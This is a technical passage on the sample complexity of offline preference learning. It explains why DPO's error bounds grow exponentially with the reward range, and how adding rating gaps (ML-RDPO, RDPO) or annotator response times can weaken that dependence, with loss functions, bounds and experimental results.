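For a general R_max, if each good response has probability e^(−R_max) under π_ref, the same calculation shows that the number of comparisons needed is proportional to e^(2R_max). The best policy's concentrability coefficient, C(π*), is only about e^(R_max). An offline error bound proportional to √(C(π*)/n) must therefore also contain a factor of about e^(R_max/2). DPO's bound from Hellinger distance already has this exponent, so only its other factors could be improved.

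The example does not rule out an offline bound that avoids the exponential dependence on R_max by depending more heavily on coverage. A dataset of several times C(π*)² comparisons would contain enough direct comparisons between the good responses, regardless of R_max. The data could also include responses of intermediate quality, which would connect the weak response to the good ones through comparisons with smaller reward gaps.

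Published results do not settle whether offline methods in general must depend exponentially on the reward range. Viano and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that this dependence was conjectured to be unavoidable, citing Das and colleagues (2024). *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a sample complexity with a factor of e^(2R_max) for linear rewards, but this is an upper bound, so it does not show that the factor is necessary. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for every method that learns from comparisons sampled from the starting policy, but that bound concerns coverage and the number of dimensions, not the reward range.

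### Adding ratings to the comparisons

A developer who cannot choose new pairs may still be able to collect more informative labels for the existing ones. Viano and colleagues add a rating gap Δ to each comparison, which estimates how much better the chosen response is. Ratings avoid the flat part of the logistic curve because an error of 0.5 in the rating gap is equally serious whether the true gap is 0 or 8.

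Their method ML-RDPO assumes that Δ equals the true reward gap plus Gaussian noise with variance v, independent of the annotator's choice once the prompt and responses are fixed. Maximum likelihood then gives the loss

−log σ(g) + (Δ − g)²/(2v),

where g is the implicit reward gap. With high probability, the trained policy's shortfall on the regularised objective is at most, up to logarithmic factors, a constant times

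√( C_max · min{ R_max² · e^(R_max), R_max² + v } · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

When the ratings are accurate, the second expression in the minimum is smaller and the exponential disappears. At v = 1, this reduces the required number of comparisons by a factor of 16 for R_max = 2.9 and about 970 for R_max = 6.9. If the ratings are very noisy, the first expression applies, and the guarantee is no worse than it would be without ratings.

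Ratings also keep the implicit reward gap that minimises the loss finite when the same response wins every comparison. With Δ = 1 and v = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, this gap is 1.003 instead of infinite. This only affects pairs in the dataset. The theorem still requires every implicit reward gap to stay within R_max, so ratings weaken the dependence on R_max but don't remove the need for bounded implicit rewards.

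A second method, RDPO, makes no assumption about the distribution of ratings but needs one for every pair. It adds the ratings to the reward in the original objective, which changes the DPO loss to

−log σ( g − (β/β₁) · Δ ).

A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight. The error bound is √(C_max · min{E_DPO, E_rating}), up to a constant. E_rating is the average squared error of the rating gaps in the data, and E_DPO is proportional to R_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of comparisons. More comparisons reduce E_DPO but not E_rating, so ratings help most when comparisons are scarce. Suppose the rating gaps have a root-mean-square error of 0.5, R_max is 2.9, Π contains a million policies and δ is 1%. Ignoring constants, E_DPO falls below E_rating after about 68 million comparisons.

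RDPO's proof limits the difference between the implicit reward gap g and the scaled rating gap (β/β₁) · Δ to the interval from −R_max to R_max. If β₁ = β and the rating gaps are as large as R_max, g can reach 2R_max. RDPO therefore allows wider implicit reward gaps than ML-RDPO. Its loss still has no finite minimum on one-sided data. For both methods, adding a chi-squared penalty replaces C_max with the coefficient of the optimal policy, but Viano and colleagues found that the penalty could make training numerically unstable.

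The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a dataset with ratings from GPT-4. A Claude model judged the responses against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO came first in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark and ML-RDPO in two, ahead of methods that used only choices or only ratings. When the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses were swapped in up to 30% of the data, RDPO's results barely changed at β₁ = 1/10 but fell quickly at β₁ = 1/40.

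Part of RDPO's advantage may come from weaker regularisation. Its theorem concerns an objective with regularisation strength ββ₁/(β + β₁), which is 0.05 at the settings used, while the DPO baseline had β = 0.1. In an experiment more relevant to the range itself, the team added a penalty for pairs on which g − (β/β₁) · Δ fell outside the interval from −R_max to R_max, and results improved for two of the models. Because the penalty applied only to training pairs, it did not enforce the theorem's assumption for other responses.

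The time an annotator takes to decide can also reveal the strength of a preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model of decision-making with this property. It proves that, for linear reward functions, adding response times to the choices makes the error grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the rewards. Its experiments use preferences between images. Recording response times requires no extra judgement from annotators, but it doesn't help with the many datasets labelled by another language model.
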